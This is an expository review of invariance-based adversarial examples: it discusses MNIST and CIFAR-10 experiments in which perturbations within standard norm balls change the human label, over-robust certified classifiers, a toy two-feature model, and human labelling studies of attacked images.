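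With LPIPS, Laidlaw and colleagues aim to cover changes that people cannot see, which they distinguish from changes that leave the correct class the same. LPIPS therefore isn't meant to be aligned in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't change the sign's class, but people can see it, so a ball of imperceptible changes excludes it. Laidlaw and colleagues also allow that the threshold for noticing a change may differ between images, which brings back the problem of choosing a radius for each one.

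The distance also has the weaknesses of the network that computes it. Sabour and colleagues made a photograph produce nearly the same late-layer activations as a picture of something else. LPIPS is less vulnerable to this because it includes the early layers, where their matches were much less close. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) raises the unanswered question of whether the opposite failure can occur, with an imperceptible change disturbing LPIPS. If such a change can put an image far from the original under LPIPS, a ball defined by that distance will exclude an image that people can't tell from the original.

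## The MNIST experiments: perturbations within the ball that change the digit

Adding a few strokes to a white 1 on a black background can turn it into a 4. Suppose the new strokes are grey, with an intensity of 0.4, and the classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. The rounding turns the grey strokes black, so the later layers receive exactly the original 1 and the classifier outputs "1", while people see a 4. No pixel has changed by more than 0.4, the largest ℓ∞ radius that MNIST defences usually aim for.

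Jacobsen and colleagues used this example in 2019 because such a classifier does well on the usual test of robustness. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can push a pixel across the cut only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and few MNIST pixels do, except at the edges of strokes. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues measured the effect of rounding alone. They ran many attacks at radius 0.3 and counted an image as lost if any attack succeeded. Accuracy under attack was 0% for an ordinary network, 64% for a network that rounded its inputs, and 88% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On unaltered digits, rounding lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.5%.

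A network can learn something close to this rounding through adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust digit networks used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x, which stays at zero until the pixel is bright enough. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a black pixel could rise to 0.5 without changing the filter's output. The rest of the network receives three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different level.

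Thresholds don't account for all of the robustness. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, a simple attack fooled it on every test image. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes many single-weight filters in another ℓ∞-trained digit network, but reports no consistent relation between the number of these filters and a network's performance.

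### Turning an 8 into a 3

The grey 4 exploits a known weakness of one classifier. To compare different kinds of classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues wrote two attacks that don't use a classifier. The attacks alter a digit until it should look like a different one, and the researchers then check which classifiers change their predictions. Tramèr and colleagues used the same approach in 2020.

The ℓ0 attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible. Given a test image of an 8, for example, it searches the training set for the nearest image of any other digit. Two digits may differ mostly in position or slant, so the search also includes every training image rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. The attack keeps the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. If that is a transformed 3, this step assumes that people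 would still read it as a 3, which is a much safer assumption than it would be for arbitrary pixel changes.

Copying the whole 3 would change more pixels than necessary. The program therefore marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters. The published example has three clusters, which gives eight possible selections. Only one cluster matters for turning the 8 into a 3, and another just adds ink at the bottom of the digit.

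The program chooses among the selections by applying each one to the 8 and scoring the result with a generative network, which estimates how likely the image is as an example of a given digit. This spares a person from inspecting every candidate and halves the average number of changed pixels. Across 1,000 test images, the attack changed an average of 25.9 pixels, or about 3% of the image, and took several minutes per image.

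### Fading one digit into another

The ℓ∞ attack can skip the clustering, because a limit on each pixel's change allows every pixel to change at once. The researchers chose in advance which digits to aim for, because some pairs gave more convincing results. A 1, for example, always moves towards a 7 or a 4. After the same search over rotated, shifted and resized training images, every pixel of the original x moves towards the target t as far as the limit permits:

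$$x'_i=x_i+\min\{\varepsilon,\max\{-\varepsilon,\;t_i-x_i\}\}.$$

For pixels that are fully black or white in both images, there are four possible outcomes:

| Pixel in the original | Pixel in the target | Result at ε = 0.3 | Result at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | 1 | 1 |
| white | black | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| black | white | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| black | black | 0 | 0 |

At radius 0.3, the strokes to be removed are still brighter than the strokes to be added by 0.4. This difference shrinks to 0.2 at radius 0.4 and would disappear at 0.5, so a modest increase in the radius can make the new digit much easier to see. A classifier that rounds each pixel at 0.5 recovers the original digit exactly at both 0.3 and 0.4.

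### How many digits changed

Whether any of these images is an invariance example depends on how people read it. In the 2019 study, 40 people each labelled 100 images. Half of the images were unaltered, and the rest came from the two attacks. With 100 altered images per attack, each one received about ten judgements. The 2020 paper adds generated images at radius 0.4 and images that one of the researchers altered by hand:

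| Alteration | Number of images | Human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 25 pixels | 100 | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, generated | 100 | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, generated | 100 | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% |

The first two rates are higher than those under the 70% agreement rule, by which the ℓ0 attack changed 48 digits and the ℓ∞ attack changed 14. The difference is probably because Jacobsen and colleagues sorted the images by the most common answer when they compared classifiers. The 2020 paper lists the 55 changed digits with the 2019 counts of unchanged and undecided digits, so its figures add up to 107 out of 100. It is safer to say that the ℓ0 attack changed about half of the digits and the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 changed between a seventh and a fifth.

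The handmade images are better evidence about which radii are safe. Each one has to stay within the same limit of 0.4 per pixel, so the jump from 37% to 88% comes from choosing the changes better. An automated attack's failure on a digit therefore doesn't show that every image in the ball around it has the same label.

If people were scored like a classifier, they would succeed on a digit only by giving the original label to every image in the ball. At radius 0.4, their answer changed for 37 of the 100 generated images, so they could score at most 63% on those digits.

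### Which classifiers notice the change

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often classifiers agreed with people, using only the images that people had given a new label. A classifier that always returns the original label scores zero on this test.

The comparison includes three defences meant to resist ℓ0 changes. ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), by Schott and colleagues, has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. ℓ0-Sparse, by another group, uses a sparse Fourier transform. On the ℓ0 images, an undefended network's label matched the human label 80% of the time, compared with 58% for ABS, 47% for Binary-ABS and 38% for ℓ0-Sparse. All four models labelled about 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

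These differences run opposite to the robustness that Schott and colleagues had measured. When an attacker could change 12 pixels, their undefended network kept 19% accuracy, ABS 78% and Binary-ABS 82%. Binary-ABS was therefore slightly more robust than ABS to changes that were supposed to be harmless, but worse at detecting changes that altered the digit. The two studies used different undefended networks, so their figures can't be combined into a single curve.

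The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 version of the experiment, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 images, below the 58% for ABS. The 2020 paper used a ResNet-18, a larger standard design, and the figure rose to 80%. With 55 images, the 2019 network was only about two images behind ABS, which gave no reason to think that ABS was worse than no defence. The ResNet-18 was about twelve images ahead, which does give a reason. Part of an undefended network's disagreement with people is evidently unrelated to robust training and shrinks with a better network.

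### Asterisks and a misleading comparison

Jacobsen and colleagues marked some results in these comparisons with an asterisk, meaning that the altered image lies outside the ball that the defence is designed for. These include two results on the ℓ0 images: 56% agreement for a network trained in an ℓ∞ ball and 27% for one trained in an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ0 change can switch a pixel from black to white, well beyond a limit of 0.3 per pixel. Switching 25 pixels completely moves an image a Euclidean distance of 5, and the ℓ2 network had a training radius of 2.

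The classifier still mislabels such an image, but the requirement to keep its prediction constant within the ball did not force the mistake. These cases don't count as attacks on the defence, although they suggest that excessive invariance can extend beyond the training radius. A network can also be excessively invariant without being robust to ℓ0 changes. When Schott and colleagues let an attacker change 12 pixels, the ℓ∞-trained network had 0% accuracy, compared with 19% for the undefended network.

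In the ℓ∞ results, classifiers agree with people less often on the images made at 0.3 than on those made at 0.4. This doesn't mean that the smaller change is the stronger attack, because the percentages cover different sets of images. Each includes only the digits with a new human label, about 21 at 0.3 and about 37 at 0.4. If a classifier got none of the 21 right and a quarter of the 37 right, its agreement would rise from 0% to 25%, but its errors would also rise from 21 to about 28.

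In 2019, the ℓ2-trained network scored 5% on the ℓ∞ images, which was one correct answer out of 21. Every other classifier, including the undefended one, scored 0%. With so few images, this comparison can't show whether robust training made matters worse in the ℓ∞ case.

### A certificate for the wrong label

The most striking case is a classifier with provable robustness. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method called CROWN-IBP. It quickly computes a range for every value in the network on a forward pass, then tighter limits on the logits on a backward pass, and trains the network on the worst case that these limits allow. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the best network had a verified error of 12.06% (a certified accuracy of 87.94%). The previous best verified error was 15.01%, so this was clear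 progress by the usual measure. The network's error on unaltered digits was 2.17%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this network on their images with perturbations of up to 0.4. On the generated images, its output matched the original test labels 96% of the time, well above the certified minimum, but matched human labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, it matched human labels 12% of the time.

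Unlike the earlier agreement figures, these must cover all the attack images, including those that people still read as the original digit, because a network that kept the original label on 96 of the 100 generated images could have agreed with at most 4 of the new human labels. Both figures are almost exactly what a program would score by always repeating the original label. People changed their label for 37% of the generated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so the original label is right for 63% and 12% respectively. The network's errors are therefore systematic, although 12% may look like random guessing among ten digits.

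The proof is sound, and nobody found an image that violates it. What failed is the assumption that the ball preserves labels.

If the network is certified for 87 of 100 digits and people change their label for 37 of the altered versions, at least 24 digits must be in both groups, and the network is certain to get their altered versions wrong. A better certificate at the same radius would raise this minimum. People could score at most 63% on the same test, so a network certified at 87% keeps its label more often than the people whose labels it is supposed to reproduce. The fall in verified error from 15.01% to 12.06% at this radius is therefore hard to read as progress towards classifying digits correctly.

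### Larger training radii, more invariance errors

ABS, the certified network and an ordinary ResNet-18 differ in many ways besides robustness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of robust training. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also trained a series of digit networks with different adversarial training radii. For the ℓ∞ case, the radius ran from 0 to 0.4. For the ℓ0 case, they substituted ℓ1 balls, which limit the total change over all pixels. They first checked that a larger training radius made the networks more robust to ordinary attacks, then tested them on the invariance examples.

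Errors on the invariance examples rose with the training radius, starting at small radii. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. This effect extends beyond the training radius, whereas robustness against ordinary attacks mostly doesn't, since a network trained at 0.3 has very little of it at 0.4.

This doesn't follow from the argument about ε\*(x), which implies an error only if the ball contains another valid digit. At a radius of 0.2, the fading attack can only lower old strokes to 0.8 and raise new ones to 0.2, so the ball around a typical digit probably contains few convincing examples of other digits. Training at 0.2 didn't require the network to keep its prediction under the larger changes, but it often did.

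Thresholds are a plausible explanation. To ignore changes of 0.2 to black pixels, a filter needs a threshold of at least 0.2. Ordinary digits have almost no mid-grey strokes, so a threshold of 0.5 would work just as well on the training data, and training would not lower it. The filter would then also miss strokes drawn at 0.4. If this is what happens, choosing a radius that preserves labels removes only the errors that the training objective requires, and the classifier can still make others that the objective allows.

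### How much weight the results can bear

Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST is usually a poor choice for research on adversarial examples, because its pixels are almost binary and its classes are mostly well separated. Defences had come closest to success on MNIST, so it is suitable for showing that success on the usual measure can be misleading, but much less suitable for estimating how common the problem is on other datasets. Both the fading attack and the threshold explanation depend on strokes that are nearly white and a background that is nearly black. The attacks also need datasets where comparing images pixel by pixel makes sense.

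The attacks don't use the classifier, so every classifier is tested on the same images and the comparison is fair. But this also means that nobody searched for the images on which a particular classifier does worst, so the error rates are probably too low. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searches against a particular network and finds large visible changes that leave its answer fixed even after adversarial training. However, Borji aims to produce an image that people can't recognize, rather than a new digit.

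The handmade images have a different limitation. The researcher who altered them was trying to change the labels, so the 88% rate shows how often a skilled person can do this with a pixel editor and doesn't indicate how often a classifier is likely to encounter such images. But the people who judged the images were free to choose the original digit and mostly didn't, which is good evidence that label-changing alterations exist inside the ball.

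Tramèr and colleagues published their code and generated images, so others could repeat parts of the work. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, did so with a small network of the same design as that of Mądry and colleagues. They trained it normally, then continued with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and tested both versions on 100 handmade images from the 2020 study:

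| Test | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered digits | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| Agreement with people on handmade images | 80.0% | 57.9% |

The fall from 80.0% to 57.9% matches the direction the original study predicts, and here the network's design stayed the same. This is only a partial replication, because it used the original study's test images and covered one small network on the same dataset. The exact values also call for some caution, since a single test on 100 images can't produce 57.9%, and 99.9% is unusually high for a network of this kind.

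Rauter and colleagues also asked ten people to relabel 500 images from the automated attack for use in experiments on remedies. They concluded that the algorithm's labels were unreliable, so anyone who generates more of these images needs people to check the labels.

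## Why over-robust classifiers still score well on test data

The network that Zhang and colleagues certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 labels about 98% of unaltered test digits correctly, even though it mislabelled most of the handmade images within that radius. This is surprising because a classifier that still labels an image "3" after the 3 has been changed into a 5 would be expected to be inaccurate. Tramèr and colleagues ask how such a network can fit its training data and why it also works on new test images.

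### Room between the training images

A network can be constant within a radius of 0.4 around each of two digits with different labels only if the two balls don't overlap, so the digits must be more than 0.8 apart. Two MNIST digits of different classes nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other, which puts them almost 1 apart. The network can therefore be constant within these balls and still fit the training data, which lacks the label-changing images inside them. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of such digits might not contain their attack images.

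This robustness carries over to new images, which fitting the training images alone wouldn't guarantee. The certificate covers 87% of the *test* digits. Under attack at 0.4, a network that Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained at that radius kept the test label for 90% of test digits, compared with 7% for one trained at 0.3. Some regularity in MNIST must therefore predict the dataset's label and survive changes of 0.4, which are large enough to alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature.

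### A task with one true feature

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a small task in which such a feature is easy to see. A coin toss sets z to 1 or −1, and the input consists of d + 2 numbers:

$$x_1=\frac z2,\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}z&\text{with probability }\frac{1+1/k}{2}\\-z&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right).$$

The last expression describes independent normal variables with mean z/√d and variance k. The oracle's label depends only on the sign of x₁. With k = 100, x₂ agrees with the oracle 50.5% of the time. Setting k = 1 + α for a small α models a cleaned dataset. With α = 0.1, x₂ agrees with the oracle 95.5% of the time.

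If an input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, lowering x₁ by 0.6 makes it −0.1 and flips the true label. The output of a classifier that returns the sign of x₂ doesn't change. Only a change of at least 1 to x₂ could alter it, so the classifier's robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is still 95.5%. But an attacker with that radius can make the classifier disagree with the oracle on every input by flipping the sign of x₁ wherever the two agreed.

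The oracle's rule has a robust accuracy of 0% at this radius, because a change just above 0.5 always alters its answer. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by robust accuracy would therefore pick the one that ignores the only number the oracle's answer depends on.

The full model also assigns the wrong label to a small share δ of the data. With δ = 1%, the x₂ classifier is 94.5% accurate, compared with 95% in the paper's Lemma 7, which leaves out this noise.

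### Many weak features

The same data can also produce a classifier that is too sensitive. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, each of the weak features x₃ to x₁₀₀₀₂ has a mean of ±0.01 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. The sign of one such feature is right 50.4% of the time, but the sign of their average is right 83% of the time. If an attacker moves each feature by 0.02 toward the wrong class, the sign of the average is wrong 83% of the time. This radius is 2/√d, so it shrinks as the number of features grows.

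According to Lemma 6, the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data uses these features, so an attacker with a radius of order 1/√d can reduce its agreement with the oracle to zero. The lemma doesn't quite hold as stated. The label noise is independent of the input, so the other features can't improve on a guess based on the sign of x₁. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is therefore as accurate as possible, and it withstands every change below 0.5.

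Making x₁ hard to learn, an alternative suggested in a footnote, repairs the argument. If a classifier misreads the sign of x₁ 1% of the time, it does best by combining evidence from all the features. With d = 10,000, moving every weak feature by about 0.05 is enough to outweigh x₁ and x₂ together on a typical input, although the true label stays the same for changes up to 0.5.

### What cleaning a dataset does

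| What the classifier uses | Accuracy before cleaning (k = 100) | Accuracy after cleaning (k = 1.1) | Change that flips a typical answer after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 50.5% | 95.5% | 1 |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 54% | 83% | about 0.01 |

These figures leave out label noise. Cleaning doesn't affect x₁, but it turns two nearly useless sources of information into good predictors. The test set was cleaned the same way, so test accuracy can't show that these predictors are unreliable elsewhere.

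Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5 in an MNIST image. This count is presumably a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in handwriting generally, but they find it fairly predictive in MNIST. Changing pixel values by 0.4 doesn't alter the count, or the image produced by rounding each pixel at 0.5, as long as every stroke is nearly white. The count can't tell ten digits apart, but the rounded image can.

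The researchers didn't compare MNIST with a messier collection of digits, so the role of cleaning there is plausible but untested. Over-robustness can also occur in data that nobody has cleaned. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They generated graphs from a known distribution, so they could calculate a node's most likely class after adding or removing some of its links. Every network kept its answer past the point where the most likely class had changed. Giving the networks the known labels of other nodes reduced this over-robustness without lowering test accuracy.

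### Why robust training favours the wrong feature

Suppose a classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights are positive. An attacker with radius ε can move each feature by ε against the correct answer. On average, a unit of weight on x₁ then contributes 0.5 − ε towards the correct answer, and a unit on x₂ contributes 0.91 − ε. Without an attacker, a unit of weight on x₂ contributes 1.8 times as much as a unit on x₁. At a radius of 0.3 it contributes three times as much, and above 0.5 any weight on x₁ pushes the sum towards the wrong answer on average.

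At a radius of 0.3, a classifier could still classify every example correctly using x₁ alone, so training doesn't have to favour x₂. But the growing advantage of x₂ may help explain why MNIST networks trained at even small radii made more invariance errors than undefended ones.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the same dependence on scale in linear regression. Training against ℓ∞ attacks increased reliance on spurious features only when they were larger in scale than the features that determined the answer, as x₂ is larger than x₁. Training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks increased it at any scale, because the attacker must divide a fixed budget among all the features the model uses.

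They also added a version of x₂ to CIFAR-10 by making most images from five classes slightly redder and most from the other five slightly greener. The more reliable this cue was, the higher the accuracy under attack, provided that the test images had it too.

The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Moayeri and colleagues compared adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard ones by pasting objects onto backgrounds from random classes. Nine of ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more accuracy than the standard ones, but only five of ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. Because the object stays the same, this test shows sensitivity to the background, not a failure to notice the object. A more direct test added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture. As the ℓ2 training radius grew, noise on the object had less effect relative to noise elsewhere. For ℓ∞ training, this happened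 on only one of two datasets.

### Fragile features and overly robust ones

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had already traced excessive sensitivity to predictive features that small changes can reverse, like the weak features above. For labels y = ±1, they call a feature g useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

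$$\mathbb E[y\,g(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,g(x+\Delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

To test whether fragile features predict the label, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on this dataset still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When every image of a class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently predicted the wrong label, accuracy was 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

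The second formula, like the usual robust error, keeps the original label y for the altered input. In the two-feature task at a radius of 0.99, the sign of x₂ is therefore robustly useful and the sign of x₁ is a non-robust feature. When the radius is too large to preserve labels, a feature can count as robust without being meaningful to people.

Later studies found limits to what fragile features can explain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made training images that contained mainly fragile features and used them for contrastive learning, which learns from images without labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, training on these images gave only 7% of the accuracy that natural images gave, compared with 78% for images made from a robust network's features. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific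 to one way of training.

Crawford and colleagues found that some attacks hardly use predictive features. At a radius of 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network had little effect on copies trained from different random starting points. At 8/255, the usual radius, almost no attacks were this specific to one network, so the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues fits those attacks much better.

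Crawford and colleagues also used standard training on images meant to contain only robust features. The resulting network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset. The same probably applies to overly robust features. Every network can use the rounded shapes in MNIST, but training a network to ignore large changes favors the use of those shapes much more strongly.

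### Training with rotations and shifts

In the two-feature task, randomizing every feature except x₁ during training would leave x₁ as the only predictor. This is a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training data to teach a classifier what to ignore. Tramèr and colleagues tried data augmentation on MNIST with small rotations and shifts. For each training digit, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift, searched the ℓ∞ ball around each result for the worst image, and trained on the worst of the ten. At radii of 0.25 and above, training worked only if they started at a radius of 0.2 and increased it gradually.

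Robust accuracy against the combined attack fell as the radius grew. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this because they made their label-changing images by moving digits towards rotated and shifted digits of other classes. But this is weak evidence that augmentation removes overly robust features, since an attacker who can also rotate and shift a digit is stronger at any radius.

Agreement with human labels is better evidence of whether a classifier is too invariant than accuracy on test data. On images where perturbations of size 0.4 changed the label people gave, networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than networks trained without them. The networks trained to be robust at large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network.

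Augmentation may have helped only partly because of the transformations chosen. Rotating or shifting a digit barely changes the number of bright pixels, and the strokes stay white, so a network can still rely on rounding. Varying the brightness of the strokes would address this directly. However, any digit drawn at a brightness of 0.4 on black is within 0.4 of a blank image, so no network could be robust at that radius if the data included such digits.

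### Is this shortcut learning?

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and passed a test with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the positions changed. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

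Overly robust features fit this definition, which explains why a test set from the same source as the training data can't expose the problem, while images altered so that their correct label changes can. Geirhos and colleagues describe excessive invariance as harmful and note that networks can ignore almost everything people use to recognize an object.

Shortcut learning is broader than excessive invariance. It also includes reliance on fragile features, and Geirhos and colleagues attribute ordinary adversarial examples partly to it. The same shortcut can make a classifier too sensitive to irrelevant changes and not sensitive enough to relevant ones. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them will miss a cow on a beach and may call a horse in a meadow a cow.

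The reason for learning the feature can also differ. Networks usually pick up shortcuts because they are easy to learn. In the two-feature task, x₂ is no easier to read than x₁ and predicts the label less well, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that relies on x₂ alone. Robust training at a large radius favors such a model because attacks of that size make x₁ unreliable. Better data can't remove an error that the training objective requires, though it can remove a shortcut.

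## Whether the usual radii preserve labels in natural images

On MNIST, the usual norm balls contain digits that people read differently from the original. This may not hold for photographs, where the usual radii are much smaller (about 0.03 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.3 for MNIST). A radius preserves the label of a photograph x only if it is smaller than ε\*(x), the distance from x to the nearest image with a different valid label, and nobody can compute that distance.

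Researchers have studied this question in three ways. Some measured the distance from each image to the nearest one in the dataset with a different label. Others tried to construct an image of another class that is closer than any in the dataset, and others showed people attacked images and asked what they saw. If an image at distance d from x clearly shows another class, ε\*(x) is at most d, so the first two methods can show that a radius is too large. People must judge whether a constructed image has a new label or is just hard to read. None of these methods can prove that a radius is safe, because the ball might contain an image of another class that nobody has found.

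### Distances between images with different labels

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image with a different label, and did the same for every test image. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, the version of ImageNet with nine broad categories. The smallest distances they found were these:

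| Dataset | Radius they treated as typical | Training image to training image | Test image to training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, images with different labels are more than twice the tabulated radius apart, so the balls of that radius around them don't overlap. This also holds for MNIST at 0.3, but at 0.4 the balls around the closest pair of training images with different labels do overlap.

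Yang and colleagues then proved that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on all of them and constant within distance r of each. This classifier gives any input the label of the nearest image in the data. An input within r of a dog image can't be closer to an image of another class, so the classifier still labels it "dog". For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual radius.

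They concluded that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on these datasets. The separation is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show whether the original label stays correct throughout the ball. Their classifier keeps the label whatever the images in the ball show. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 is well within the theorem's limit, yet people gave a new label to 26% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand at that radius. The same problem arises when distance is measured by the number of pixels changed. In a comparison by Goodfellow that left out the 1s, the closest two MNIST digits of different classes differed in 63 pixels, but changing about 25 well-chosen pixels was often enough to change a digit's label.

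The gap between these numbers arises mostly because the nearest photograph of another class usually has a different background, pose and lighting. The ℓ∞ distance is especially uninformative because it depends only on the largest difference in any colour value. A distance of 0.212 between two CIFAR-10 images means that the largest difference across their 3,072 colour values is 54 of the 255 steps. It doesn't measure how much one would have to change a picture of a dog to make it look like a cat.

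### Changes of 25 to 32 steps on CIFAR-10

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had people classify original and altered photographs. For each norm they tested on CIFAR-10, they used 100 photographs and divided 99 people recruited online into three groups. One group saw unaltered photographs. Another saw photographs altered to fool the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with an adjustment that kept them looking as much like the originals as possible. The third saw changes of the same size, but with the adjustment reversed so that the attack would also mislead people. Each person sorted 25 images into the ten classes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

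| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to look similar | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.1, accuracy | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1, confidence | 4.45 | 3.98 | 3.04 |
| ℓ2 of 6, accuracy | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ2 of 6, confidence | 4.31 | 4.37 | 2.97 |

An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is about 25/255, slightly below the 27/255 at which a perfectly robust classifier exists for the training images. Such a classifier would keep the original label throughout the 0.1 ball, even though an attack within that ball left people choosing the original label for barely a third of the images. People's accuracy also depended heavily on what the attack searched for. At the same radius, it fell by 12 percentage points when the attack tried to preserve the image's appearance and by 55 when the attack tried to disrupt it.

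It is less clear that these photographs acquired a *new* label. They seem to have been mostly hard to make out, since people were unsure of their answers and their 36% accuracy was still well above the 10% that guessing would give. Sharif and colleagues also had a team member edit MNIST digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels in each. People gave the original label for only 3% of those digits, with a confidence of 4.19, so they evidently saw a different digit.

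Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, provide better evidence that a slightly larger radius can change an image's label. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, then searched an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.125, about 32/255, for the image with the highest loss. The result often looked like a picture of another class, whereas the same search on an ordinary network gave what looked like a noisy copy of the original. Gradually blending the original into the robust network's result gave a plausible transition between the two classes. The same happened in an ℓ2 ball of radius 4.7.

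They wrote that changes of this size "would allow to truly change the class of the image", and that training against them would be impossible. They judged the images by eye and didn't run a panel, so there is no rate to compare with those from MNIST. But the pictures are constructed examples of another class, which distances between images in a dataset can't provide. They suggest that a radius of 32/255 is too large for at least some photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that some defences have aimed for that radius.

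The comparison between the two networks also affects how to interpret older studies in which adversarial images hardly influenced people. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly find changes that people ignore, so the fact that people weren't misled is weak evidence that every image in the ball keeps its label. An adversarially trained network relies more on what people can see, so attacking it is a better way to find images that people would relabel.

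### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The customary radius, 8/255, is only a third to a quarter as large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under RobustBench's attacks, beating the previous record of 71.07%. The network failed on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

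Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images and marked each answer as low or high confidence. The people had no time limit, and afterwards they labelled the unaltered versions. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. They called 39% of the 727 invalid images deceptive, because the network and most of the people chose the same new class. In one, a photograph of a horse came to look like a dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

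| Attacked image | Number | Share of the network's errors | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | about 284 | 11% | 2.8% |
| Ambiguous | about 443 | 17% | 4.4% |
| Valid | 1,902 | 72% | 19.0% |

So changed or unclear labels could account for about 28% of the errors that remained in 2024, or 36% using the people's average error rate on these images instead. This share would probably grow as networks improve. A network with 80% robust accuracy makes 2,000 errors, and if these 727 images were still among them, they would make up more than a third.

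But most of the errors are real. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy only to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would average 96.46% on the same set, so a gap of 17 percentage points remains.

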